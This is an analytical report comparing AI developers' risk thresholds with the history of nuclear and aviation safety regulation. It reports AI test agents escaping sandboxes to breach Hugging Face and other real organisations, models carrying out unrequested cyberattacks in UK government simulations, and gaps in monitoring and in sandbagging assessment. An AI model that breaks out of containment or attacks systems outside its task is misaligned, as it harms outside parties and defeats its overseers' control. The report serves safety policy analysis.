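One of OpenAI's reasons for reclassifying nuclear weapons risks is that fissile material is very hard to get, which suggests an attack is unlikely. OpenAI also says that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting, but that only limits who can run the test and has no bearing on how likely an attack is.

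Suppose two dangers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing 10,000 people, an expected toll of ten deaths a year, and evaluators have a good test for only one of them. Under the "measurable" criterion, the developer sets thresholds and prepares safeguards for the danger it can test, and only does research on the other. If new evidence raised the untested danger's probability to 1 in 100, its expected toll would rise to 100 deaths a year, but it would still fail the criterion.

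OpenAI has this rule because it wants measurable thresholds, so that it knows when a model has become capable enough to pose a risk. That is sensible, because a company that promised to stop at a threshold it couldn't measure would have to guess when to stop, and might hold back a harmless model or release a dangerous one. Outsiders also could not tell whether it had kept its promise.

This is a good argument against setting a threshold without a test, but a developer can still isolate its models and plan a response. OpenAI partly accepts this. If it suspects that a model is sandbagging, it may assume a cautious upper bound for the model's true ability. It must also report on its safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, but only once the model has reached the High or Critical threshold in a tracked category.

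The criterion also gives the developer an incentive to put off inventing a test, because the danger stays out of the framework's strictest provisions until a test exists. The developer also decides how much to spend on that work. OpenAI promises to review its Research Categories periodically but sets no deadline for finishing the tests.

### What the law added to OpenAI's list

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the company's list of risks because the Code names both.

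A law can name a risk without providing a way to test for it. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of assessing manipulation, and that monitoring after release may address it better than evaluations before release. It also describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory. A regulator who checked only whether OpenAI's document covered the risks named in the law would find them all.

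In the same document, OpenAI describes a better way to handle poor measurements. It says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This rule adds safeguards when there is uncertainty, whereas the "measurable" criterion leads to fewer safeguards against dangers that nobody can measure. A standard could apply the cautious rule to every danger on its list, though developers would object that some capabilities are almost impossible to rule out.

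### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. One covers AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. A third covers misaligned AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit catastrophic sabotage. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

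| Danger | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Risk tiers | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Listed, but still under research | No separate threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Risk tiers | No separate threshold |
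| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Listed, mainly for monitoring after release | No separate threshold |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked, replication research only | Mostly exploratory tiers | Threshold for misaligned systems |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Threshold |

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind set its level for manipulation in the same year that OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The two companies build similar products, so whether a danger gets a threshold depends partly on each company's judgment.

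Ease of testing influenced Anthropic's choices too. Its research threshold mentions several fields, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, which it calls "more tractable to assess" than the others. It also argues that faster AI research alone could bring on every other danger on the list very quickly. That is a reason to test AI research first, but the argument does not cover a model that greatly speeds up weapons development while contributing little to AI research.

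Even the easier field has been difficult to measure. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The company revised this definition twice, in April and July 2026, and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered autonomy, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR, an outside evaluation organisation, assessed the part on automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but disagreed about whether they had reached the early warning threshold, because it found it plausible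 that they had already crossed it.

On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded that the model had not met the threshold but called this conclusion uncertain. Zinner notes that both can be true, since the assessment covered a single model and the statement to investors concerned the company's direction. Anthropic's decision shows that a developer can act on a forecast when it has no clear measurement.

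Crossing a threshold now has fewer automatic consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads its competitors. It argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

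### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had made these models less likely to refuse cyber tasks because the *Preparedness Framework* requires evaluators to test models with almost no refusals. An attacker might find a way around the refusals, so the requirement makes sense. But a model that rarely refuses is more dangerous than the one customers use, so the test needs stronger containment than the product.

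OpenAI's test plan assumed that the environment would isolate the agents from one another and from outside systems. METR, which investigated the incident separately, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Joining the attack was common in that test, but the agents influenced each other, so these were not 700 independent failures.

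Monitoring was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* says that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. That is hard to reconcile with the alarm that reached OpenAI's staff in June, unless the alarm came from a different kind of monitoring, so OpenAI's narrower statement is safer to rely on.

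The agents compromised part of an outside company's infrastructure before Hugging Face detected and contained them. OpenAI also paid for the incident in lost time. It stopped many research runs, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.)

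The incident was foreseeable. More than a year earlier, OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to bypass sandboxing (the isolation of a program from other systems) or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. But the warning applied only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which was only a Research Category, and OpenAI had not fully designed against the scenario.

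OpenAI has since written a rule for responding to alarms, which it lacked in June. If its expanded monitoring system flags a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The company estimates that the new monitoring increases the computing used to run models by about 20% where it applies. Opponents of mandatory testing could fairly cite this substantial increase, but OpenAI accepted it within weeks of the break-in.

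By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and that training should take place without live internet access. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. These changes amount to a new design basis for the company's research, and OpenAI adopted them after an accident that the old design basis had not prevented.

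### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and accessed real companies' systems without authorisation.

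The evaluators had assumed that the tests could not affect real organisations, but they had misconfigured the environments. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the breaches went back to April and that malicious code from one model had run on 15 systems. The earliest breach was disclosed only months later. Other developers may have had similar failures without noticing them.

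People disagree about what caused the breaches. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as resulting from the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of "misaligned goals". It later retreated from this position, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

The choice between the two explanations matters less for a safety standard than it might seem, because each breach required both an environment with a way out and a model that used it. There would have been no harm if the evaluators had configured the environment correctly, or if the model had stopped when it reached a real company's system. A standard that covered only the model or only the environment could therefore miss one of the two causes.

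Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. These breaches were far smaller, but a developer would still want to study them as early warnings, because the same weakness in containment could matter much more with a more capable model.

### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for this kind of behaviour in a full simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the institute gave models cyber tasks and recorded whether they attacked targets outside the task's scope. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

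The plan relied on the simulation for containment, and no real system was damaged. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. These percentages therefore measure how the model behaves on hacking tasks without one of its main safeguards. The failure rate for ordinary customers could be much lower.

The results show that this failure was neither rare nor especially hard to test for under those conditions. If each run is independent, a tester who tried each model ten times would have had a 3% chance of missing the attack in Astra and a 52% chance of missing it in GPT-5.6 Sol. The second figure is a good reason to require more than ten runs.

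The comparison also suggests that the problem may grow with capability. Astra carried out the unrequested attack more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and is the first model OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two models are too few to establish a trend. But the institute found the difference between them by measuring what they did unasked. OpenAI's capability thresholds would not have revealed it on their own, because they measure what a model can do.

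These percentages are only a small part of what is needed to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. To kill many people, a model that attacked the wrong target would also have to reach a system on which lives depend, and damage it faster than the operators could respond. If the attack happens in 29.2% of runs and the later steps together have a 1 in 1,000 chance, the probability of disaster is about 1 in 3,400 per run. If the later steps have a 1 in a billion chance, it is about 1 in 3.4 billion. None of the 2026 cases provides a figure for those steps, so someone who thinks a mass-casualty event very unlikely can accept all of this evidence without changing their mind.

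A developer can still measure the earlier step, no matter how likely the later ones are. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

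## How did nuclear regulators treat accidents they thought too unlikely?

For about two decades, American regulators did not require reactors to withstand an accident that melted the core and broke the containment, because they thought it too unlikely. They narrowed this exclusion after Three Mile Island in 1979 and again after Fukushima in 2011. The exclusion is unusually well documented because the regulators published their reasons, one commissioner published a long dissent, and a federal court reviewed part of the policy.

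### The maximum credible accident

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated American reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in 1975. In 1957 the AEC published a study of an accident in which a reactor lost its cooling water, the emergency cooling failed and the containment building broke open. The study estimated up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The AEC took its probability from a poll of experts, who suggested about one such accident in a million years of reactor operation, but it admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

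In 1962 the AEC adopted rules on where companies could build reactors. An applicant had to show that a site was acceptable in a "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that regulators considered believable. According to *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, an NRC history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, analysts assumed that the core melted and immediately released all its noble gases, half its iodine and 1% of its other solid material into the containment building. They also assumed that the building held, so the rules did not cover a meltdown that broke the containment.

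This assumption was reasonable for small reactors. But in the mid-1960s, according to a short official history by the NRC, manufacturers began selling plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when operating experience covered only plants of about 200 megawatts or less. They did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. A core keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after the reactor shuts down, and a larger core produces more. Experts began to worry that molten fuel could burn through the reactor vessel and then the concrete beneath it, which they called the "China syndrome".

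Until then, experts had treated a meltdown and a containment failure as independent events. They still did so at a meeting in November 1965, according to an American Nuclear Society review of a history by David Okrent, who sat on the AEC's advisory committee of reactor experts. By June 1966 the committee was discussing what a large mass of molten fuel would do to the containment. Suppose that a meltdown has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, and that the containment fails for unrelated reasons in one meltdown out of 1,000:

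- If the two failures are independent: 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million per year
- If a meltdown always breaks the containment: 1 in 10,000 per year

The combined accident is a thousand times more likely in the second case, even though the estimate for a meltdown is the same.

In 1966, at the committee's urging, the AEC appointed a task force under the physicist William Ergen. In its October 1967 report, the task force described a meltdown as improbable and emergency cooling as reliable, but acknowledged that an accident could breach the containment if the emergency cooling failed. Regulators could no longer rely on the containment to hold in every accident.

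The AEC responded by trying to prevent meltdowns. It required more reliable emergency cooling and moved research money away from the study of molten cores. The advisory committee disagreed, and in February 1968 it recommended also studying ways to cope with a meltdown. An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, thought such research unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

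The exclusion now depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at full scale. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho drained the water from a small electrically heated model and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the coolant ran out through the same break that had drained the model. The analysts' methods had not predicted this result, though it did not show that real systems would fail, because the simulated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw it, which damaged its credibility when the news came out.

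### WASH-1400

Regulators considered a meltdown too unlikely to consider in their reviews, but early attempts to estimate its probability failed badly. In the mid-1960s, one contractor estimated from limited operating data that a major accident might happen as often as once in 500 years of reactor operation. A second estimate put the probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. AEC staff judged both estimates useless, and the agency did not publish them.

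Manufacturers and outside experts also disagreed about how likely a reactor was to fail to shut down after a routine disturbance. Manufacturers argued that this would practically never happen, and General Electric put the odds at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called that figure "nonsense". Outside experts put the odds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee, had considered causes that disable several backups at once, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

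During this dispute, the AEC's staff settled on an informal goal of no more than one major accident per million reactor-years, and no more than one per 10 million from any single scenario. Nobody could check whether a plant met the goal, because even a fleet of 100 reactors would need 100,000 years to accumulate 10 million reactor-years of operation.

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, to produce a better estimate. Nearly 60 experts worked on the resulting *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400, which was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. The final version, published in 1975, estimated one core meltdown in about 20,000 years of reactor operation. For 100 reactors, that is one meltdown every 200 years on average. According to the study, most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant, so this figure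 did not contradict the informal goal for major accidents, but it did mean that a large nuclear industry should expect a meltdown eventually.

WASH-1400 also found that small leaks, ordinary disturbances followed by further failures, and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the sudden rupture of the largest cooling pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. General Electric, which badly underestimated the odds of a failed shutdown, had correctly warned in the 1960s that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps.

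Critics attacked the study's data, calculations and comparisons with other risks, with good reason, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for parts of the study, including the overall risk estimate. However, analysts can correctly identify a plant's weak points even when they cannot defend their estimate of the overall risk, and the study's findings about small leaks and operators proved important within weeks.

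### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread the water level and thought the core was covered, so they cut off the injection of cooling water. According to *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events* (Liu, 2025), more than two hours passed before someone closed a second valve in the same line. About half the fuel melted.

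The plant's safety analysis was supposed to cover this accident. Analysts had shown that the plant could withstand a large pipe rupturing, and assumed that it could therefore withstand a smaller leak. That was reasonable for the amount of water lost, but the slow leak gave the operators two hours of misleading signals in which to make the wrong decision.

Hydrogen from the damaged core burned inside the containment building, but the pressure stayed within the design limit, and residents received negligible doses of radiation. The barriers had protected the public from an accident nobody had planned for, which a defender of the old approach could cite in its favor. But the plant had come close to a complete meltdown, and nobody had shown that the containment would hold in one.

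The NRC commissioned an inquiry led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. The inquiry reported in January 1980 that "some important accidents are outside or are not adequately assessed within the 'design envelope'", in effect the design basis. It also found that regulators did not treat some key systems as related to safety, and that reviews of plant designs took little account of human error.

The problem with key systems arose because excluding an accident could also leave its causes uninspected. The NRC's *Affirmation Session 80-39* (1980), which includes a draft of a later rulemaking notice, explains that the NRC reviewed only equipment classed as "safety grade", a class that depended on the design-basis accidents. If a valve or gauge played no part in those accidents, the NRC did not check whether it worked or whether the operator maintained it.

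### Extending the design basis

The NRC first acted on hydrogen, which forms when the overheated metal around the fuel reacts with steam. Its hydrogen rule required plants to control the gas after a severe accident. Operators of reactors with the smallest containments had to fill the containments with a gas in which hydrogen cannot burn. Operators of some reactors with medium-sized containments had to install igniters to burn off the hydrogen before it built up. The NRC exempted pressurised-water reactors with large, dry containments because hydrogen had more room to spread in them. Nourbakhsh calls the rule the first significant regulation meant to limit the effects of a severe accident.

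The AEC left the worst accidents, known as Class 9, out of its environmental reviews because it judged their probability to be about 1 in 100 million. In 1980, its successor, the NRC, issued an interim policy, *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, that required reviewers to consider very improbable accidents if they were physically possible.

A broader change seemed likely on 2 October 1980, when the NRC announced that it was considering whether plants should be designed for accidents beyond the existing design basis. It asked the public whether safety reviews should evaluate meltdowns, whether practical improvements could limit the harm, and how far analysts should assume that safety systems had failed or that operators had defeated them. The NRC acknowledged that regulators had not required safeguards against these accidents because they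 considered them too unlikely, and said that Three Mile Island was a reason to reconsider.

Five years later the NRC withdrew the proposal. Its *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985) concluded that existing plants posed "no undue risk" and needed no immediate new rules for severe accidents, citing the many changes operators had made since 1979. Studies had found that weaknesses varied from plant to plant and that operators could usually fix them cheaply. The commissioners therefore planned a systematic examination of each plant. They also wanted designers of new plants to complete a probabilistic risk assessment.

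This was a serious argument for dealing with severe accidents plant by plant. But it did not support the confident claim about risk, as Commissioner James Asselstine pointed out in his dissent. Estimates for a typical plant ran from one meltdown in 1,000 years to one in 100,000, and the NRC relied on the middle value of one in 10,000. For 100 reactors running for 15 years, these figures give very different chances of at least one meltdown:

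- One in 1,000 years: 78%
- One in 10,000 years: 14%
- One in 100,000 years: 1.5%

Asselstine accused his colleagues of choosing the middle figure and ignoring the range. If the three estimates are equally credible, their median is one meltdown in 10,000 years, but their mean is about one in 2,700 years because the highest estimate dominates it. The advisory committee had recommended using the mean. A regulator who wants to exclude an accident as too unlikely can make the case look stronger by reporting the median.

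### A limit of 0.1%

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals to define how much nuclear risk was acceptable. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people in the surrounding area, the risk of dying from cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

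If a person's chance of dying in any other kind of accident is 1 in 2,000 each year, the first limit allows the nearby plant to add up to 1 in 2 million. Regulators can compare a risk estimate with these goals, which they cannot do with the phrase "too unlikely". The goals also cover both mild and severe accidents, so a designer cannot meet them on paper by leaving meltdowns out of the calculation.

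The numerical goals cover only deaths, however. An accident that forced a whole region to evacuate but killed few people could stay within both limits. The goals also don't specify how certain an estimate must be. In 1985, Asselstine had quoted the NRC's chief safety officer, who considered confidence in an estimate as important as the estimate itself.

### Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC

The 1985 policy came before a federal appeals court in a case about the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. A local group, Limerick Ecology Action, wanted the NRC to consider design changes that would reduce the harm from a severe accident. The NRC's appeal board refused because, under the policy statement, individual licensing cases were not supposed to deal with such measures.

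The Third Circuit (1989) ruled for the group on this point. Because the NRC had issued a policy statement, not a binding rule, it had to defend the exclusion in each case as if the statement did not exist, and it had not done so. In the statement, the NRC did not assess the cost or effectiveness of any design change, or conclude that plants were already so safe that no change could be worthwhile.

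The court also doubted that a general finding of "no undue risk" could apply to every plant. Such a finding did not account for how many people lived near each one. The same accident with the same probability is a larger risk in a more populated area, and the NRC expected about seven million people to live within 50 miles of Limerick by 2000.

The NRC then argued that severe accidents were "remote and speculative", a category that environmental reviews may leave out. The judges noted that the agency had never made this finding in the case. Pennsylvania also persuaded them that such a finding would be irrational after Three Mile Island and the $50 million the NRC had spent studying severe accidents. Emergency planning rules already assumed that a serious accident might happen.

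The ruling applied environmental law, which requires an agency to consider alternatives but not to adopt them, and did not change the NRC's reactor safety rules. The court accepted that agencies may ignore truly remote risks. The NRC had to consider the design changes, and the commissioners asked their staff to explore what "remote and speculative" meant, according to a later NRC staff paper. An agency that wants to exclude a risk as too remote must make that finding openly and give evidence for it.

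### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. It shook the Fukushima Daiichi plant about 22% more strongly than it was designed for, but the running reactors shut down and the emergency generators started. Then a tsunami about 14 metres high arrived. The plant's design basis was a tsunami of 5.7 metres, raised from an original 4 metres. Water flooded the generators and electrical equipment, cooling failed in three reactors, and their cores melted.

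The reactors withstood an earthquake somewhat larger than the one they were designed for because engineers had built in a safety margin. They were more vulnerable to flooding, since a wave that topped the defences could disable several backups at once. Two reactors on higher ground kept emergency power and avoided a meltdown.

The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had reason to doubt the 5.7-metre figure. In 2002 a Japanese government panel had warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO used that assessment to calculate a possible tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. It asked an engineering society to study the question further and had not raised its defences by 2011. Liu instead objects that large tsunamis recorded in the area between 1704 and 1933 averaged 22.8 metres. That average is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers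 only waves big enough to be recorded and is little help in estimating how often one would reach this site.

The outcome of a foreseeability test can be uncertain. Japanese courts considered much the same warnings, including TEPCO's calculation, and reached opposite conclusions about whether the Fukushima disaster was foreseeable. In 2022 a Tokyo court held former executives liable to the company for 13 trillion yen in a shareholder suit, but an appeal court reversed that judgment in 2025. In a separate criminal case, judges acquitted executives, finding that they could not have foreseen a tsunami of this size.

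An NRC task force on Fukushima found that the design-basis tsunami was too optimistic and did not fully account for the historical record. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the 'Design-Basis Event'* compares this with New Orleans, where flood planners excluded some past hurricanes as outliers. It adds that people often misunderstand design events. A levee built for a "100-year storm" faces a 1% chance of such a storm every year, so the chance of at least one in a century is 63%.

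### The orders of 2012 and the rule of 2019

In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to make the emergency preparations that it added to its general regulations in 2019. It also required every plant to have reliable water-level gauges in its spent-fuel pools. It required stronger containment vents on certain boiling-water reactors, but later decided not to require filters on those vents.

In 2015 the NRC proposed making the main requirements permanent. *NRC Seeks Comments on Proposed Rule to Ensure Mitigation of Severe Reactor* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2015) describes the central requirement as continuing to cool the fuel after any event that disables all of a site's alternating-current power. A flood, an earthquake or a cause nobody has thought of could lead to that loss, and the same stored pumps could be used whatever the cause.

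The operator still has to protect the pumps, though, which requires an estimate of how large a flood to expect. After Fukushima, the NRC told operators to reassess the floods and earthquakes their sites might face. The staff's draft of the final rule would have required operators to protect the emergency equipment against these updated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to remove this requirement and continue dealing with the new estimates plant by plant. The commission had already decided in 2015 that detailed guidelines for managing a meltdown would stay voluntary.

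The majority could argue that the reviews of individual plants were already under way and that many sites had little left to fix. The dissenters objected that the rule would let a plant base its preparations on flood and earthquake estimates made decades earlier. Their objection is strong, because outdated estimates were a large part of what went wrong at Fukushima. An operator could have the right pumps and still lose them to a flood it had already predicted in its own reassessment.

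Other countries have given these accidents a formal place in design. In 2012 the International Atomic Energy Agency, a United Nations body, included "design extension conditions" in its reactor design standard. These are accidents beyond the traditional design basis that designers must still address, under less strict criteria. Liu gives the approximate frequencies from joint work by American and Canadian regulators:

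| Category | Expected frequency per reactor | What the designer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated events | More than once in 100 years | The plant copes without fuel damage |
| Design-basis accidents | Between once in 100 and once in 100,000 years | Any release stays within set limits |
| Design extension conditions | Less than once in 100,000 years | The plant can prevent severe fuel damage or limit its effects |
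| Practically eliminated conditions | No single figure | The event is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely |

The last row still lets the designer exclude an accident, but only if evidence justifies it. That is an improvement on leaving out every accident below the design basis. As Liu notes, though, the scheme helps less with events nobody foresaw, because a designer can't assign a frequency to them.

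American rules may change again, because a May 2025 executive order from President Trump told the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, mainly to speed up licensing. The order also calls for strict limits on when the agency can demand design changes after construction starts. These would protect builders from costly delays but could make it harder to act on a danger discovered during construction.

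### Does the lesson transfer to AI?

Engineers understand the physics of a reactor, can test its pumps and valves separately, and have decades of experience with a small number of basic designs. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a frontier AI model will behave, and developers release new models every few months. Unlike a reactor, a model can also be copied and run elsewhere. An AI regulator can't simply adopt a nuclear limit such as one accident in 100,000 years, because nobody could show whether a model met it.

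Nuclear experience is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse. The NRC's staff left sabotage out of the risk analysis for Limerick because existing methods could not assess it, although they judged that the added risk fell within the existing uncertainties. Deliberate attacks are among the main dangers discussed for AI, so a regulator who set them aside until someone could calculate their probability would leave out much of the problem.

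A decision to exclude an accident from safety analysis can become outdated in any technology. When reactors were small, nuclear regulators assumed that the containment would hold, and they kept that assumption as manufacturers built much larger ones. They also assumed that an analysis of a large leak covered small leaks, until operators misread a small one. Neither mistake was specific to nuclear physics. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it assumed that its test environment would isolate agents that turned out to be capable of breaking out. An environment that contains a weaker model can fail to contain a stronger one, even if the safety plan stays the same.

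The difference in knowledge may strengthen the comparison. Regulators had good physics and an expert committee that warned them in 1966, but they reconsidered the design basis only after an accident 13 years later. But AI developers may learn faster, because small failures are more common and they can change a test environment in weeks, as OpenAI did after the break-in at Hugging Face.

A harder objection is that this history is selective, because people remember the excluded accidents that happened and forget the many that never did. Excessive caution also does harm. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr calculated that nuclear power was safer than almost any other technology, and complained that experts' caution was producing "nuclear hypochondriacs". If stricter rules had led utilities to burn more coal, air pollution could have killed more people than the rules saved.

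That is a good argument against requiring safeguards for every conceivable accident, but it does not justify keeping an exclusion after the reasons for it no longer hold. If the AEC had written in 1962 that designers could assume an intact containment only for reactors of up to 200 megawatts, the exclusion would have come up for review the next year, when a utility ordered a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek in New Jersey. The AEC could then have examined the danger before issuing permits for dozens of still larger plants. An AI standard could likewise let a developer leave out a scenario only while its models remain below a stated capability level.

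## Where do aviation, chemical and vehicle rules draw the line?

Nuclear regulators drew the line at accidents they considered credible, but regulators of aircraft, chemical plants and automated cars drew it differently. Aviation rules set a maximum probability for each failure, with lower limits for failures that have worse consequences. US chemical-plant rules require operators to analyse their worst release, however unlikely. UN rules for automated driving require a car to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions. The driving rules are the closest existing model for an AI standard, because they set binding performance requirements for systems that usually depend on machine learning.

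### One failure in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, requires any failure with catastrophic effects to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for manufacturers, translates this as about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from British regulators, who derived it from rough assumptions when they certified Concorde:

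- Severe accidents from all causes: about 1 in 1 million flight hours
- Accidents caused by the aircraft's systems, assumed to be 10% of these: 1 in 10 million
- Each catastrophic failure, assuming no more than 100 different ones: 1 in 1 billion

For convenience, the British regulators assumed that an aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failures. They had found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the probabilities, so they gave each failure an equal share of the total allowed risk. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failures, all exactly at the limit, systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, the rate the regulators had assumed for all causes together.

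Even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight hour matters across a large fleet. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in total. A failure at the limit has a 7% chance of happening at least once, and 100 different possible failures, each at the limit, would cause seven or eight catastrophes on average. The FAA does not treat the limit as a target accident rate, and it considers airliners' safety record in service acceptable. It also rejects a calculated probability below the limit if experience shows that the failure can occur.

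Catastrophic failures are the most severe of four classes that have a probability limit:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Usual analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | A review of the design and installation |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 100,000 | Mostly qualitative |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | Detailed safety analysis |
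| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | Detailed safety analysis |

A manufacturer has to identify possible failures and classify them by severity before it considers how likely they are. It therefore has to show that a catastrophe is rare, rather than leave it out because it seems rare, and the worst outcomes require the strongest evidence.

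### No single failure may be catastrophic

The FAA requires designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure, and to ensure that the aircraft would survive. This prevents a manufacturer from depending on one extremely reliable part, which a probability limit alone would allow.

This rule protects against mistakes in the estimates, such as the nuclear regulators' early assumption that a meltdown and a containment failure were independent. Even a rare shared cause can greatly increase the risk. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if two sensors fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both, the chance of a crash is 1 in 10 million per hour, which is 100 times the limit. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.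 Developers would struggle to show this for many AI safeguards. If one copy of a model monitors another, for example, an input that deceives one may also deceive the other.

A narrow exception covers failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not happen. The manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to make that case. An AI standard could include a similar exception, but it would rarely apply, since experts disagree about most of the catastrophes in question.

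A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a backup fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours. The chance that it has failed at any given moment averages about 0.5%. If the main system also fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 20 million per hour, which is 50 times the limit. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of its regulations, acknowledges that the earlier rules did not stop the agency from certifying aircraft with such hidden failures. The new rules limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight.

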